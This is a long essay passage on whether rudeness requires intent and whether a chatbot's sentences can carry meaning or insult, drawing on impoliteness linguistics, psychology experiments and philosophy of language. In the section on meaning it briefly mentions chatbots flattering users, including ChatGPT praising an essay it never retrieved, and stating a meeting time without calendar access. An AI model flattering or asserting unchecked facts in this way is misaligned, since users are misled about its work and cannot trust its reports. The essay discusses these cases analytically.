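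These categories are broader than those on the criminal lawyers' scale. The editor who knows that a curt reply will hurt and the reviewer who only suspects it both commit incidental offences. The friend who forgot how much work had gone into the draft and the writer whose crossword remark went astray in the mail system both commit unwitting offences, although only the friend should have known better.

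Goffman's typology sorts offences by how the offender *appears* to witnesses to have acted, and witnesses can be wrong. He also thought that witnesses start by presuming intent. Whatever attitude a person's conduct implies, they will assume that he adopted it "more or less willfully".

The offender can try to overturn that presumption. Goffman described a standard sequence for repairing an offence, in which someone challenges the offender, the offender offers an explanation or amends, the offended person accepts, and the offender thanks them. The offender may explain that the act was unintentional or a joke, or admit that it was as bad as it looked but say that he was not himself or was following orders. Goffman observed that offenders also show themselves ready to "pay a price" for hurt they caused innocently. If lack of intent cancelled the offence, an explanation would be enough.

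### What linguists disagree about

Linguists began to study impoliteness seriously much later than politeness, and they have not agreed on what it is. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, Locher and Bousfield (2008) found that the contributors agreed on little beyond the idea that impoliteness is behaviour that aggravates face in a particular context. One of the main disagreements was over the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intentions.

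Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness* collects the competing definitions. Derek Bousfield defines impoliteness as "intentionally gratuitous and conflictive" attacks on face, which the speaker delivers on purpose. For Janet Holmes and colleagues, language is impolite if the hearer judges that it threatens their face or social identity and breaks the norms of the setting, "whether intentionally or not". The blunt friend's comment on the draft could therefore be impolite under Holmes's definition but not under Bousfield's.

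Marina Terkourafi distinguishes rudeness from impoliteness. A remark is "rudeness proper" if the hearer recognises the speaker's intention to threaten face, and merely impolite if the hearer attributes no such intention. She would call an unintended slight that the hearer takes as unintended impolite but not rude, while Bousfield wouldn't call it impolite at all.

Taken literally, Terkourafi's definitions also don't cover a case where the hearer wrongly believes that the speaker meant to insult them. This isn't rudeness proper, because there was no such intention to recognise, and it isn't impoliteness, because the hearer attributed one to the speaker. The same is true when a user wrongly believes that a chatbot is trying to hurt them.

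Locher and Watts, two contributors to the 2008 collection, argue that researchers should explain such matters in the terms ordinary people use. In ordinary English the main term is "rude". Lancaster University's *Terms for Impoliteness* reports that "rude" occurs about 18,000 times in two billion words of British and American English, while "impoliteness" occurs about 30 times. People regularly describe interrupting, pointing, eavesdropping and smoking as rude, though people usually do these things for some reason other than to offend.

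The linguist Jonathan Culpeper, who wrote the Lancaster pages, also collected 100 reports from British undergraduates of conversations in which someone had made them feel bad. Their descriptions fell into six main groups. The most common was "patronising", followed by "inconsiderate" and then "rude". People can be patronising while sincerely trying to help, and inconsiderate through lack of thought.

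Ordinary usage therefore gives little support to a definition of rudeness that requires intent. Linguists can define a technical term more narrowly, and deliberate attacks on face may well deserve separate study. But such a definition can't show that someone who calls a chatbot's reply rude is misusing the word.

### Why Culpeper changed his definition

In 2005 Culpeper defined impoliteness as arising when a speaker intentionally communicates an attack on face, when a hearer perceives or constructs the behaviour as an intentional attack, or both. An innocent remark could count as impolite, but only if the hearer took it as a deliberate attack. His 2008 definition kept this structure. He later defined impoliteness, on the Lancaster pages, as a negative attitude towards behaviour that conflicts with how people expect, want or think others ought to behave. The behaviour must cause offence, or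 people must presume that it does. Under this definition, intent is only one of the factors that can make the offence worse.

Culpeper explains that linguists in the 1990s and early 2000s used intent to pick out "genuine" impoliteness. Two lines of research weakened that approach. Some scholars argued that a speaker's intentions do not always exist before a conversation and may form during it. Others, including Culpeper, found that people sometimes consider an act offensive even when they think it was unintentional.

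Culpeper gives the example of a woman who was deeply offended by a male friend's remark about her "curves" but rated it low for intent. The friend also asked whether she had put on weight and compared her bottom to Jennifer Lopez's, and she replied with a sarcastic "thanks". Lancaster University quotes her as saying that she felt "embarrassed and fat", that nobody had ever said anything like that to her before, and that he wasn't joking. The remark doesn't meet the 2005 definition, because he apparently wasn't attacking her face and she didn't think he was.

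A single report of someone taking serious offence without perceiving full intent is enough to refute the claim that people do so only when they perceive it, but it can't show how often this happens. Taking offence also differs from judging someone rude. A widower may find an innocent question about his wife painful without thinking the questioner rude. Culpeper also found that members of the public call some unintended acts "rude" or "impolite", which is important to the argument because it concerns judgments of rudeness and not only offence.

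Culpeper suggests accommodating such cases by dividing intent into components, such as wanting a certain effect, having a plan, being able to carry it out, being responsible for the act and foreseeing its consequences. A weaker kind of intent might require only responsibility for the act or control over it, and a still weaker kind only that the result was foreseeable. Culpeper takes the "curves" remark to meet at least the foreseeability condition.

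Foreseeability seems better understood as a separate ground for blame than as a weak form of intent, because it is the standard of negligence. If it counted as intent, most thoughtless remarks would be intentional, and the claim that rudeness requires intent would exclude little besides pure accidents. Culpeper's 2021 article comes close to separating foreseeability from intent when it notes that people can blame a speaker for failing to predict offence.

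Culpeper expected such blame to be more common in close relationships, where people know enough about each other to predict what will hurt, and his reports fit that expectation. The standard is harder to apply to speech for a wide audience. He quotes Marchand's objection that a speaker facing a diverse public can't reasonably foresee how everyone will interpret a statement. The objection is strong when a listener has an unusual sensitivity that the speaker couldn't know about, but weaker when the wording would hurt almost anybody.

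Stavros Assimakopoulos, writing about hate speech, proposes another substitute for intent, which is the intention that the speech act reveals. Others can hold the speaker accountable for that intention, whatever the speaker actually had in mind. His approach avoids having to prove a private mental state, but hearers can disagree about what a remark reveals.

*Taking offence at the (un)said* (Parvaresh and Tayebi, 2020) analyses such a disagreement from the TV show *Love Island*. A contestant, Maura, has chosen Tom to spend a night with her in the villa's private bedroom. As she approaches, Tom tells the other men it will be interesting to see whether she is "all mouth", meaning that she talks boldly but doesn't follow through. When she asks, he repeats the remark, and he seems baffled when she gets angry. Parvaresh and Tayebi think Tom sincerely saw nothing inappropriate in it, although his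 first response to her question was evasive.

Parvaresh and Tayebi conclude that hearers play a more active part in taking offence than theories centred on the speaker's intentions allow. A hearer may reasonably draw a conclusion that the speaker never meant to communicate, but the hearer is responsible for drawing it. They selected scenes in which the speaker and hearer disagreed, so their examples show how such offence arises but not how common it is.

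### How perceived intent changes the response

Intent still matters to people who have taken offence. Lancaster University summarises earlier research in which people judged hurtful messages more hurtful, malicious and immoral if they thought them intentional. *Appraisals and distancing responses to hurtful messages* reports that perceived intent also affects how far people distance themselves from a friend or dating partner who has hurt them, as do the intensity of the hurt, its frequency and the quality of the relationship.

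Bippus and Young (2012), in *Using Appraisal Theory to Predict Emotional and Coping Responses to Hurtful Messages*, surveyed 217 people about hurtful messages they had received in various relationships. Recipients' judgements about intent, how often such messages came and what the messages put at risk predicted every way of coping the survey covered except positive reappraisal, which means looking for something good in the experience.

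Perceived intent may matter less for whether couples talk a problem through. For a dissertation, Sun (2017) surveyed 513 people in romantic relationships. How constructively they communicated after a hurtful exchange was related to how hurt they felt and to their "communal strength" (roughly, their readiness to put a partner's needs first), but not to whether they thought the hurt was intentional. People might avoid someone who hurt them on purpose but be no less constructive when they do talk about it.

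Researchers who study workplaces often cannot establish intent, and their main definition of incivility allows for that. Andersson and Pearson (1999) introduced the concept of workplace incivility in *Tit for tat?*, defining it as "low-intensity deviant behavior with ambiguous intent to harm the target" that also violates the workplace's norms of mutual respect. *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, a review of later research, cites a 2001 finding that more than 70 per cent of employees experience incivility.

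The intent is ambiguous to the target and onlookers, but not necessarily to the person who acts. A manager who leaves someone off an invitation list usually knows whether it was deliberate. If a leaked email later reveals that it was, the omission no longer fits the definition of incivility well, although the act itself has not changed. Incivility, like Goffman's types, is therefore a category based on what others can tell.

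Andersson and Pearson examined how incivility can spiral into increasingly intense aggression. Uncertainty about intent could contribute to this, because someone who mistakes an oversight for a snub may respond with a real snub. The 70 per cent figure, however, doesn't measure how much of the behaviour was deliberate, and the people responsible may have been busy rather than spiteful.

### Whether offence makes people see intent

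Surveys of remembered insults cannot easily show whether people feel more hurt because they think a remark was deliberate, or think it was deliberate because it hurt. Experiments provide evidence of both effects.

In *Whose Words Hurt?* (Almagro, Hannikainen and Villanueva, 2021), ordinary people judged how offensive apparently factual statements were. Their judgements depended on the speaker's intent, but also on the statement's effect on the audience and whether the speaker belonged to the group in question. Yet when participants stated their general principles or compared two contrasting cases, they mostly said that intent was what counted and tended to deny that the speaker's identity was relevant. People may therefore accept "it can't be rude, because nobody meant anything by it" as a principle and still judge particular remarks by other standards.

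*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) gives evidence of influence in the other direction. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about the chairman of a company. In one version, the vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent to helping it.

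Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 30 per cent said he had done so intentionally.

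Participants also rated how much blame or praise the man deserved on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in how people use the word "intentionally".

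The editor who knows that a curt reply will hurt, and does not care, resembles the chairman. Most people would probably say that the editor hurt the author intentionally, even though the editor was trying to save time. That ordinary usage would fit the Stanford Encyclopedia's verdict on the man who pumps poisoned water better than Anscombe's verdict.

Philosophers disagree about what the results show. Adams and Steadman did not dispute how people use the word "intentionally", as Knobe noted in a reply, but they suspected that people say it to blame the chairman rather than to describe his state of mind. The two chairmen's attitudes also differ, since indifference to causing harm is worse than indifference to doing good. Participants may have been responding partly to the first chairman's callousness, which is close to what many philosophers of manners regard as the core of rudeness.

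In a later experiment on offensive speech, Almagro Holgado, Hannikainen and Villanueva (2023), in *Who Has a Free Speech Problem?*, gave short scenarios to progressives and conservatives. On topics that mattered to them, both groups found a remark more offensive when the speaker was on the other political side. Participants tended to attribute bad intent when they found a remark offensive, even if the scenario explicitly described attitudes that conflicted with that intent.

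Almagro Holgado and colleagues also concluded that attributions of intent help explain why people found opponents more offensive. On this account, people first suspect an opponent's motives and then find the words worse. The researchers' observation about offensive remarks in general suggests the reverse, that people first find the words offensive and then suspect the motives. A statistical link between the two judgements can't easily show which comes first, and both explanations may be true.

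A single word can lead a hearer to infer hostile intent. Heffer's *Offence-Presumptive Terms* discusses expressions that are not inherently offensive but that hearers may presume to be, such as "kneecap" in the metaphorical sense of bringing something to its knees. A hearer who knows only the violent meaning could infer that the speaker is hostile.

Taking offence can help convince a hearer that the speaker meant to offend, so the hearer's conviction is weaker evidence of intent than it may feel. This applies at least as much to a user who is sure that a chatbot was spiteful, since people readily attribute minds to machines.

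### The dispute over microaggressions

Unintended offence is especially contentious when the remark touches on race or sex. Korman, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguity Under Scrutiny*, describe microaggressions as subtle, offensive and typically ambiguous comments directed at members of minority groups. For example, an American of East Asian descent might say she is from Milwaukee, and a white acquaintance might ask where she is *really* from. He may only be curious, or he may be implying that people who look like her can't be real Americans.

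The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in 2017 that researchers had not defined microaggressions clearly enough, relied too heavily on recipients' own reports, and lacked good evidence that the remarks reflected prejudice or aggressive motives. He recommended abandoning the term. The psychologist Monnica Williams replied that researchers can identify microaggressions and that evidence links the tendency to commit them with prejudice. On this view, a remark can be a microaggression even if the speaker sincerely says they meant no offence, because it may still express a prejudice.

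Korman and colleagues tested how observers judge such remarks. In their first experiment, 457 people each read one story. In one, a surgeon called Samantha enters a patient's room in a white coat, and the patient asks, "When will the doctor be here?" In a second version, Samantha has come straight from a run and is sweaty and in exercise clothes, which provides an innocent explanation for the mistake. In a third, the surgeon is a man in exercise clothes. Other stories involved race. Participants rated offence, intent to offend and blame from 0 to 6.

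Blame averaged 4.51 for the clear microaggressions and 3.01 for the other two versions combined. Perceived intent averaged 2.79 and 1.95 respectively, both below the midpoint of the scale. Perceived intent did not fully account for the differences in blame. It explained 28 per cent of the variation in blame on its own, and adding the version of the story raised this to 35 per cent.

A second experiment, with 391 people and two of the stories, varied what readers learned about the speaker's beliefs. The table gives the average ratings when the speaker made the offending remark and uses the beliefs from Samantha's story as examples.

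| Information about the speaker's belief | Intent to offend | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.47 | 3.98 |
| Prejudice: he generally assumes that doctors are men | 2.31 | 4.00 |
| Ignorance: he doesn't know who his doctor will be | 2.06 | 3.26 |
| A mistake with a possible innocent cause: he sees her in exercise clothes and assumes she can't be the doctor | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Other participants read that the patient held the prejudiced belief but said only "Good morning, how are you today?" They gave him an average blame rating of 1.56. Participants blamed him little when his prejudice didn't show and much more when it came out in a remark, even though they didn't think he was clearly trying to offend. This fits the view that rudeness is disrespect shown in what a person does, whether or not the person means to show it.

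The results also support one of the critics' worries. Readers who knew nothing about the patient's beliefs blamed him as much as those who knew he was prejudiced, so they had probably inferred the prejudice from one question. That inference may often be right, but the experiment can't show how often, because the patient is fictional. Blame fell by about half when the story offered a possible innocent explanation, and real listeners often don't know whether there is one. The participants were observers rather than targets of the question, and about three-quarters of those in the first experiment were white.

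Lilienfeld's objection to the word "aggression" seems fair. One standard definition in social psychology, quoted by Lancaster University, limits aggression to behaviour "directed towards the goal of harming or injuring another living being". Few of the readers' ratings suggest that they saw such a goal in the patient's question. But someone who accepts the objection can still call the question rude, because a patient who assumes that a woman in a white coat can't be the doctor slights her even without wishing to hurt her.

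## Whether words can insult when no one means them

People can find a remark rude without believing that the speaker meant to offend, but the speakers in those cases still meant something. The man who mentioned his friend's "curves" was commenting on her figure, and the patient who asked when the doctor would arrive wanted to know. Some philosophers argue that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning because nobody means anything by them. If they are right, a chatbot that prints "you idiot" insults the reader no more than pavement cracks that happen to spell the same words.

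### What it takes to mean something

Most versions of this argument start from an analysis that Paul Grice published in 1957. Grice asked what it is for a person to mean something by an utterance on a particular occasion. Philosophers call this speaker's meaning and distinguish it from sentence meaning, which is what the words mean in the language. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, breaks Grice's answer into three intentions:

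1. The speaker intends the audience to form a certain belief, or to respond in some other way.
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be part of the reason why the audience responds.

Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre normally has the three intentions that Grice's analysis of meaning requires. They want people to believe there is a fire, to realise that the shout is meant to make them believe it, and to believe it partly because they realise this. If a nervous tic produces the same shout, the audience may run just as fast, but on this analysis the person meant nothing by it.

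The later conditions separate telling people things from other ways of changing their minds. Suppose a colleague wants a writer to learn how poor a draft is and secretly leaves a scathing review of it on the shared printer. The writer finds the review and forms the intended belief, but the colleague has hidden the intention and so has not told the writer anything. If the colleague hands over the review openly, the writer can see the intention, but the review would have been just as convincing from anybody. If the colleague instead says "Your draft is poor", the writer's response does depend on recognising what the colleague is trying to communicate.

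Grice's three conditions concern what people mean, so they don't yet imply anything about the meaning of a chatbot's sentences. For that, the sceptic needs the further claim that sentences get their meaning from such intentions. Grice did hope to explain linguistic meaning in terms of speaker's meaning, and Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, show how many later philosophers gave speakers' intentions a part in fixing which words a person has used and what they refer to. With that claim added, the argument runs as follows:

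1. A sentence has meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. Therefore, the sentences that language models produce have no meaning.
4. A sentence without meaning cannot insult anyone.
5. Therefore, a language model's sentences cannot insult anyone.

### Bats and ant trails

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is an influential early statement of the sceptical view. It argues that a system trained only on form, which for a language model means strings of text, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The paper defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, and the training text supplies only the form. This argument covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. Chatbots also learn from ratings, although a rating carries little information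 about what a word refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend both premises of the argument for their title's conclusion. Their case for the premise that meaning requires intentions begins with ambiguity. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," where "bat" could mean the flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. She thinks the thing in the window is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is the equipment, and they naturally assume that she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is nevertheless false. If it is false, her intention must have helped to fix the meaning of "bat", even though the other meaning was more natural to her listeners.

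The meaning of other words depends partly on what the speaker intends. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. "Your draft is quite good" also depends on the speaker, because "quite" tends to weaken praise in Britain and strengthen it in America. If a British author gets that sentence from a chatbot and feels slighted, this reasoning implies that there is no fact about whether the praise was faint or warm.

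Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument that also covers sentences with no obvious ambiguity. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give meanings to the same string of letters. Conventions narrow this down, but something still has to connect an utterance with one set of conventions. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about a car, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is using. She cannot make words mean whatever she likes, because she needs some reason to expect her listeners to understand. On this view, a string produced without any intention belongs to no particular language.

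These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions. Software replaces each token with a number before the model processes it, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Networks of the same type can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing about the numbers shows that they stand for words. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Random sampling can also lead a model to contradictory answers, whereas a person choosing among several wordings expresses the same thought with any of them.

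Hattiangadi and Schoubye think chatbots' replies seem meaningful because readers supply the meaning. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. Sita automatically reads the trail as English, but in doing so she effectively pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". On this account, a user hurt by a chatbot's "you idiot" would be reacting to an ersatz insult.

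The point that "bat" has a single number holds only for the model's input. In later layers, the numbers for "bat" near "cave" differ from those for "bat" near "cricket", and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that language models finely distinguish word senses. A state that corresponds to the animal and helps produce the word "bat" is fairly close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention. They can reply that a network's numbers could stand for anything. But a scientist could also interpret brain activity in countless ways, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain what ties Sita's concepts to bats and why nothing comparable could tie a model's states to bats. The claim that a model could intend only to predict tokens also commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

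The comparison with the ant is misleading too. The ant would have left the same trail if English had never existed, but a chatbot's reply depends on how people use English and on what the user has just typed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to a related point by imagining a community whose texts have the same word patterns as English texts but very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would produce the same sentences as one trained on English, so they conclude that it responds to statistical patterns and not to meaning. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from either community's pages, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. They can still reply that a photocopy preserves what an author meant, while a chatbot's sentence may be one that nobody has written before.

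### Other sources of meaning

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen trace the meaning of words to their history. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She has never heard of Peano before. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can pick up names from its training text in the same way.

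Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor, because borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but see none that models can't. This puts them between the sceptics, who require specific intentions, and those who think meaning needs no intention at all.

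Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a system can refer to the main causal source of the relevant information in its training, whether or not it intends to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer called Muhammad dominated the training data, a chatbot telling a customer of the same name his credit score might be referring to the boxer. In 2025 Cappelen and Dever went much further, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with its own beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić complain that this does not explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

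*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes the intentions to the people who design the system. A thermostat's display can be true because somebody designed it to show the temperature, even though the thermostat intends nothing. When a bank's computer addresses an email to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer even if no employee has him in mind. Stone and Stojnić think this kind of explanation works for form letters and station signs but not for chatbots, whose designers don't decide what each sentence should convey. The explanation is also slightly odd for a chatbot's insults, which the designers were usually trying to prevent. Its defenders could answer that designers want every word to keep its ordinary meaning, including words they hope the chatbot will never use.

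### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. They think chatbots may well lack these intentions, because training favours text that raters like and doesn't guarantee a steady preference for getting any one message across. A flattering chatbot might simply favour replies that begin with "Yes". But Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, even when people are talking.

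Their best evidence comes from mistakes. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She would lose the point because her answer was false, and it could not be false if it meant nothing. Yet she never intended to use the word "rats". In another example, a doctor sends a nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Similarly, when a phone changes "you idol" to "you idiot", the recipient understands the words correctly but is wrong about what the sender meant.

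According to Stone and Stojnić, which word someone has used depends on the item their mind selects, largely unconsciously, from its store of words, and on the history that connects this item with other people's uses, rather than on the speaker's intentions. The sporting "racket" goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A speaker who says "racket" has used whichever of these words the selected item descends from. Waves that leave the same letters on a beach have not produced a word, because they did not select an item from a store of words.

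Language models seem to meet this condition. During training, a model comes to represent some occurrences of "racket" with numbers that help to predict "tennis" and "serve", and others with numbers that help to predict "din" and "banging". It uses these patterns when it generates text. Stone and Stojnić compare the model with a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules.

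Their theory also gives the expected result for Sita, who selected the word for the animal and therefore said something false. The bat example fits both theories because she selected the word she intended. A slip of the tongue is a better test because the speaker selects a word she didn't intend, and what she says has the meaning of the selected word.

A sceptic might reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English, and that this intention gives "rats" its usual meaning. Involuntary speech weakens this reply. A woman whose tic makes her swear may not intend to speak at all, but strangers who hear her correctly identify the swear word. The sceptic could then argue that she has used the word intentionally at other times. But that argument no longer requires an intention behind the utterance itself, so it is harder to explain why other people's past uses of the word aren't enough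 to give it its meaning.

Stone and Stojnić's argument is less certain for words such as "she", "that" and "tall", whose reference or standard changes with the context. They argue that conventions settle these too, and offer the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if "her" referred to Reagan, although the speaker obviously means Thatcher. This suggests that a rule about parallel sentences can override an obvious intention. It doesn't show that a rule exists for every such word, and "quite good" may still have no settled meaning when a chatbot produces it.

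For most sentences, though, their view seems more convincing than the sceptics'. It sets what they call a low bar for meaning, and leaves open whether the chatbot itself means or asserts anything. It also makes sense of people's complaints. ChatGPT called an essay by the writer Amanda Guinzburg "stunning" without having retrieved it. Anyone who calls this empty flattery assumes that the words praised the essay, just as anyone who calls a reply insulting assumes that its words have an insulting meaning.

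### Insults by convention and by inference

Some sentences are offensive by convention as well as by their literal meaning. *Linguistic impoliteness and religiously aggravated hate crime in England and Wales* (Culpeper, Iganski and Sweiry, 2017) uses a list of "conventionalized impoliteness formulae" that Culpeper had drawn up earlier. The list includes threats, curses, dismissals, condescending remarks and personal insults such as "you idiot". Culpeper included a type of phrase only if more than half of its occurrences in a two-billion-word collection of English were in contexts that one could interpret as impolite.

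That threshold allows for friends who call each other idiots affectionately. Culpeper and colleagues claim only that the formulae have a default interpretation, which people can apply even when they see the words out of context. The default depends on the intentions of many earlier speakers rather than those of the current speaker, since "you idiot" would hardly have become a standard insult if people had not kept using it to insult one another. When a chatbot prints the phrase, the default interpretation comes from that same history.

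*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* classes a sentence nearly identical to "Thank you so much for ruining my day" as a kind of implied impoliteness in which polite wording clashes with the words around it. "Thank you" conventionally expresses gratitude, but people are not grateful to someone who has ruined their day. The hearer therefore concludes that the speaker is not giving thanks, looks for another attitude that would explain the wording, and infers resentment or scorn. Part of the offence is explicit, because "ruining my day" is an accusation. But when someone says "thank you so very much" to a person who has just damaged their car, the offence depends entirely on the inference.

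It isn't clear what this inference could be about if the words come from a chatbot. If the chatbot can't have its day ruined and resents nothing, the hearer's conclusion about its attitude is false. The hearer may still know what a person would have meant by the sentence, and may be right to call its style sarcastic. But the scorn then comes from a speaker the hearer has imagined, much as in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning. Their account is hard to believe about "you idiot" but much more plausible about sarcasm. An implied insult isn't necessarily milder than an explicit one. In a small study by Culpeper, people rated remarks as more impolite when the wording departed from convention.

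In the hate-crime study, Culpeper and colleagues read the prosecution files of 17 cases from 2012–13 and collected everything defendants had allegedly said or done at the scene that was arguably offensive. They classified 89.3 per cent of these items as conventional formulae, compared with 41 per cent in the reports Culpeper had collected from British students.

Angry people may fall back on ready-made phrases because these take less thought. But Culpeper and colleagues warn that explicit abuse is also more likely to be reported. One defendant allegedly told his victims "See you next Saturday" as the police led him away, which sounds harmless unless you know that he had regularly turned up on Saturdays to harass them. Similar remarks may be common but rarely recorded in case files.

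The 89.3 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to impoliteness in general, and it doesn't measure intent, because the researchers classified wording. A person can shout a stock insult without planning it, and the man who promised to return on Saturday may have chosen his words more carefully than someone who swears. The finding does suggest that people can recognise much abusive language from its wording and setting before they know what the speaker intended.

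In England and Wales, under the Crime and Disorder Act 1998, religious hostility aggravates an offence if it motivated the offender or if the offender demonstrated it. According to the Law Commission, whether someone demonstrated hostility is "a wholly objective question". Prosecutors can therefore rely on what the words conveyed without proving a hostile motive, but they still need an offender who used the words.

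### From an insulting sentence to an act of insulting

A dictionary can print "you idiot" as an example without insulting its readers. Philosophers distinguish sentences from speech acts, which are things people do with sentences, such as requesting, warning, promising and apologizing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Speech Acts*). J. L. Austin divided what a speaker does into three acts. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this division to a chatbot that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. Producing the sentence is the locutionary act, asserting it is the illocutionary act, and getting the user to rely on it is the perlocutionary act.

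Writing "you idiot" to someone can involve three acts, which are producing the words, insulting the reader (the illocutionary act) and hurting the reader's feelings. A chatbot can produce the words, and they can hurt, but philosophers disagree about whether the reader has been insulted. *The Polite Liar* treats models as performing illocutionary acts, while other philosophers deny that they perform any. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes an intermediate view that models may be capable of some speech acts, namely assertions. On that view, a chatbot might assert that a draft is poor and still be unable to insult its author.

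Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts that a model's sentences have their conventional meanings and takes no position on whether models have intentions. But Tiehen argues that speech acts require intentions *about minds*, because a speaker must aim to affect the audience through their recognition of that aim. Tiehen also argues that understanding minds requires understanding causes, and adopts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that standard language models cannot learn about causes because they start from statistical patterns alone. In Tiehen's example, a church chatbot that answers requests for prayers can print "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought, but it is only a "prayer parrot" because it has no conception of anyone who might hear the words and respond.

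The premise about causes is doubtful. Pearl's limit applies to systems that learn only from passive data, but developers also train models by rewarding them for the results of their outputs, which gives them something closer to experiments. Models also do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of the most deeply nested questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for people. Tiehen has to explain such scores by saying that models have learned how words like "belief" and "desire" are used together, without understanding the states they refer to.

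Insults may not need the kind of intention Grice describes. Daly's classification allows for unintended insults, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could pray without meaning to. An insult need not be a sentence either, since a guest can insult a cook by salting the soup before tasting it. The sceptics' claim that meaningless sentences cannot insult therefore needs its own defence. Tiehen acknowledges that the argument may fail on accounts that treat speech acts as expressions of a speaker's mental state. On such accounts, a chatbot would still need an attitude to express.

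Other philosophers emphasise social standing. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. An insult need not describe anything, but the requirement about sanctions would extend naturally to insults. People who insult others risk a rebuke or the loss of a friend, and it is unclear what a chatbot risks. Fenoglio (2026) holds in *Asymmetric Communication* that users can interpret and challenge a model's output but that the model makes no commitments. Fenoglio argues that more capable behaviour would not change this, because commitment depends on having a position in a practice where participants hold one another to account.

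In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find weighty considerations both for and against the claim that chatbots make assertions. One response is to recognise something weaker, such as "quasi-assertion", which is like assertion but without the beliefs and intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses this idea and considers an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. If the announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why not when a computer does? Passengers may learn from the message in the same way whatever the speaker's state of mind, but the paper argues that there is another reason to distinguish chatbots' talk from human assertion.

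Passengers can learn a gate number from a loudspeaker without caring who or what is behind it, but if it announced that everyone at Gate 9 was an idiot, they would want to know whether an employee had said it. A computer fault could produce the same sentence with the same meaning, but the passengers would then have much less reason to think that anybody held them in contempt.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) classifies demeaning and stereotyping text from generative systems as illocutionary acts. This can help researchers sort harmful outputs, because text can have the form of a demeaning act no matter what produced it. But the label doesn't establish that a model performed the act.

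A person can insult someone with a model's words. Leighton points out that what a chatbot writes often reflects the intentions of the people who prompt and deploy it. A manager who asks for a crushing reply to a trainee, reads the result and sends it has insulted the trainee, even though a program chose every word. If a chatbot that nobody told to be harsh sends the trainee the same reply, the words are just as insulting, but it may be that no one has insulted the trainee unless the chatbot can have aims of its own.

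## Whether the intentional stance gives a language model intentions

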